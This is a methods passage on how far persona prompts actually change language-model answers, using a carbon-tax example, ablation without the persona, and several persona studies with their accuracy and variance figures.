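An answer that matches the assigned stance is weak evidence that the persona prompt worked if the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, 19 of 31 models in *Greener Than Humans?* scored above the German average both for emotional concern about the environment and for how they think about environmental problems. If a climate campaigner persona supports the carbon tax on such a model, its support might only reflect the model's default stance. Tom's opposition would be better evidence, because the prompt probably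 had to change the model's answer.

Two models can therefore produce the same position for Tom for different reasons. The invented scores below run from 1 (firmly against the tax) to 7 (firmly for it).

| | With Tom's prompt | Without a persona | Effect of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | −4 |

Swapping the model reveals no difference, since Tom scores 2 on both. Removing the persona shows that his prompt moved Model B four times as far as Model A. If $x$ is the stance with the prompt, $d$ the default stance and $e$ the effect of the prompt, then:

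$$x_A - x_B = (d_A - d_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Here the difference between the persona's effects on the two models cancels the difference between their defaults (0 = −3 + 3). Any drift back towards the defaults would therefore make the two versions of Tom take different positions. The researcher can detect this risk only by testing both models without the persona.

*Greener Than Humans?* is a partial real example that covers three models and six professional roles. On average, the roles moved Grok 4.1 by 2.03 points from its default, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.68 and GPT 5.2 by 1.28. These are distances on a plane with two 0-to-10 scales, one for emotional concern and one for thinking. Because a distance has no direction, the figures don't show whether the roles brought the models' positions closer together.

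Researchers can also remove the persona to test whether it makes answers more accurate. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, had two small models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as about 2,350 Americans. Each persona gave up to eight facts about a respondent, such as age, income and religion. Llama-2-13B chose the respondent's real answer 37.0% of the time without these facts and 36.6% with them. Qwen3-4B did so 39.1% of the time without them and 39.8% with them. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

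The personas may still have changed many individual answers without changing the average. Accuracy changed noticeably on a few questions, such as one about confidence in the United Nations. Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from the same prompt without the persona and look at individual questions as well as the average.

### What remains after the persona is gone

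Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the persona leaves the model's trained assistant character in place. In their experiment, the model also had information that it was playing someone with a name and a past.

The result therefore depends on what the researcher removes. Suppose Tom scores 2 with his full prompt, 3 without the stance line, and 6 with no persona prompt. Removing the stance line shifts the score by one point, and removing the rest of the prompt shifts it by another three. A researcher who removed only the stance line might conclude the persona has little effect.

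Earlier messages can also preserve a persona's influence after its removal. When Zhang and colleagues removed Caspar's persona, his previous refusals were still in the story, and the model could continue in the same manner. They therefore treat efficacy as the minimum share of decisions that the persona changed, and adherence as the maximum. For GPT-5.5, that share is between 17% and 86%.

Even the minimum is uncertain, because the models produced each action only once and some of the differences could be chance. This matters most for Gemini, whose efficacy of 7% leaves little room for such differences.

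One judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the decisions, determined what each persona called for, classified the actions and graded the interviews. It came from the same developer as one of the six tested models. Three of the researchers checked a sample, and on every judgement used in the main results, the judge's labels agreed with their majority at least as well as they agreed with one another. But on the decisions where they could recalculate efficacy, it was 18% using their labels and 25% using the judge's, so the judge may have made the personas look more effective than they were. Neither figure applies to the whole study, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include many conflicts between persona and default.

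### Why some studies find that the persona explains almost everything

In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, while in Roytburg and Ippolito's four-model networks it explained 5.6% of the variance in comments per post. The two studies measured very different outcomes. The ADHD prompts set the trait that the questionnaire measured, at widely different levels. Moltbook biographies don't specify how many comments the model should attract, and the researchers didn't choose personas that differed widely in popularity. The number of comments also depended on the other agents.

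Even within the ADHD study, the persona's measured effect depended on the outcome used. Compared with no persona, the moderate persona raised the average self-report by only 3.8 points, but the judges' average rating by 13.4. Similarly, the characters in *ANIMASK* described themselves accurately in interviews but mostly acted as the model would have without the persona.

The persona's share of the variance also depends on what else the researcher varies. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gave agents ten personas and set their tasks in three stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in how often agents read, talked to others or ran tests. But within a single story, the persona explained up to 64% of the variance on average, and some personas always succeeded at the task while others always failed.

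A direct question about the carbon tax is more like the ADHD questionnaire than the comment count, because Tom's prompt contains the answer. The prompt has much less detail about how hard he argues his case and when he concedes a point, so the underlying model probably has more influence on those behaviors.
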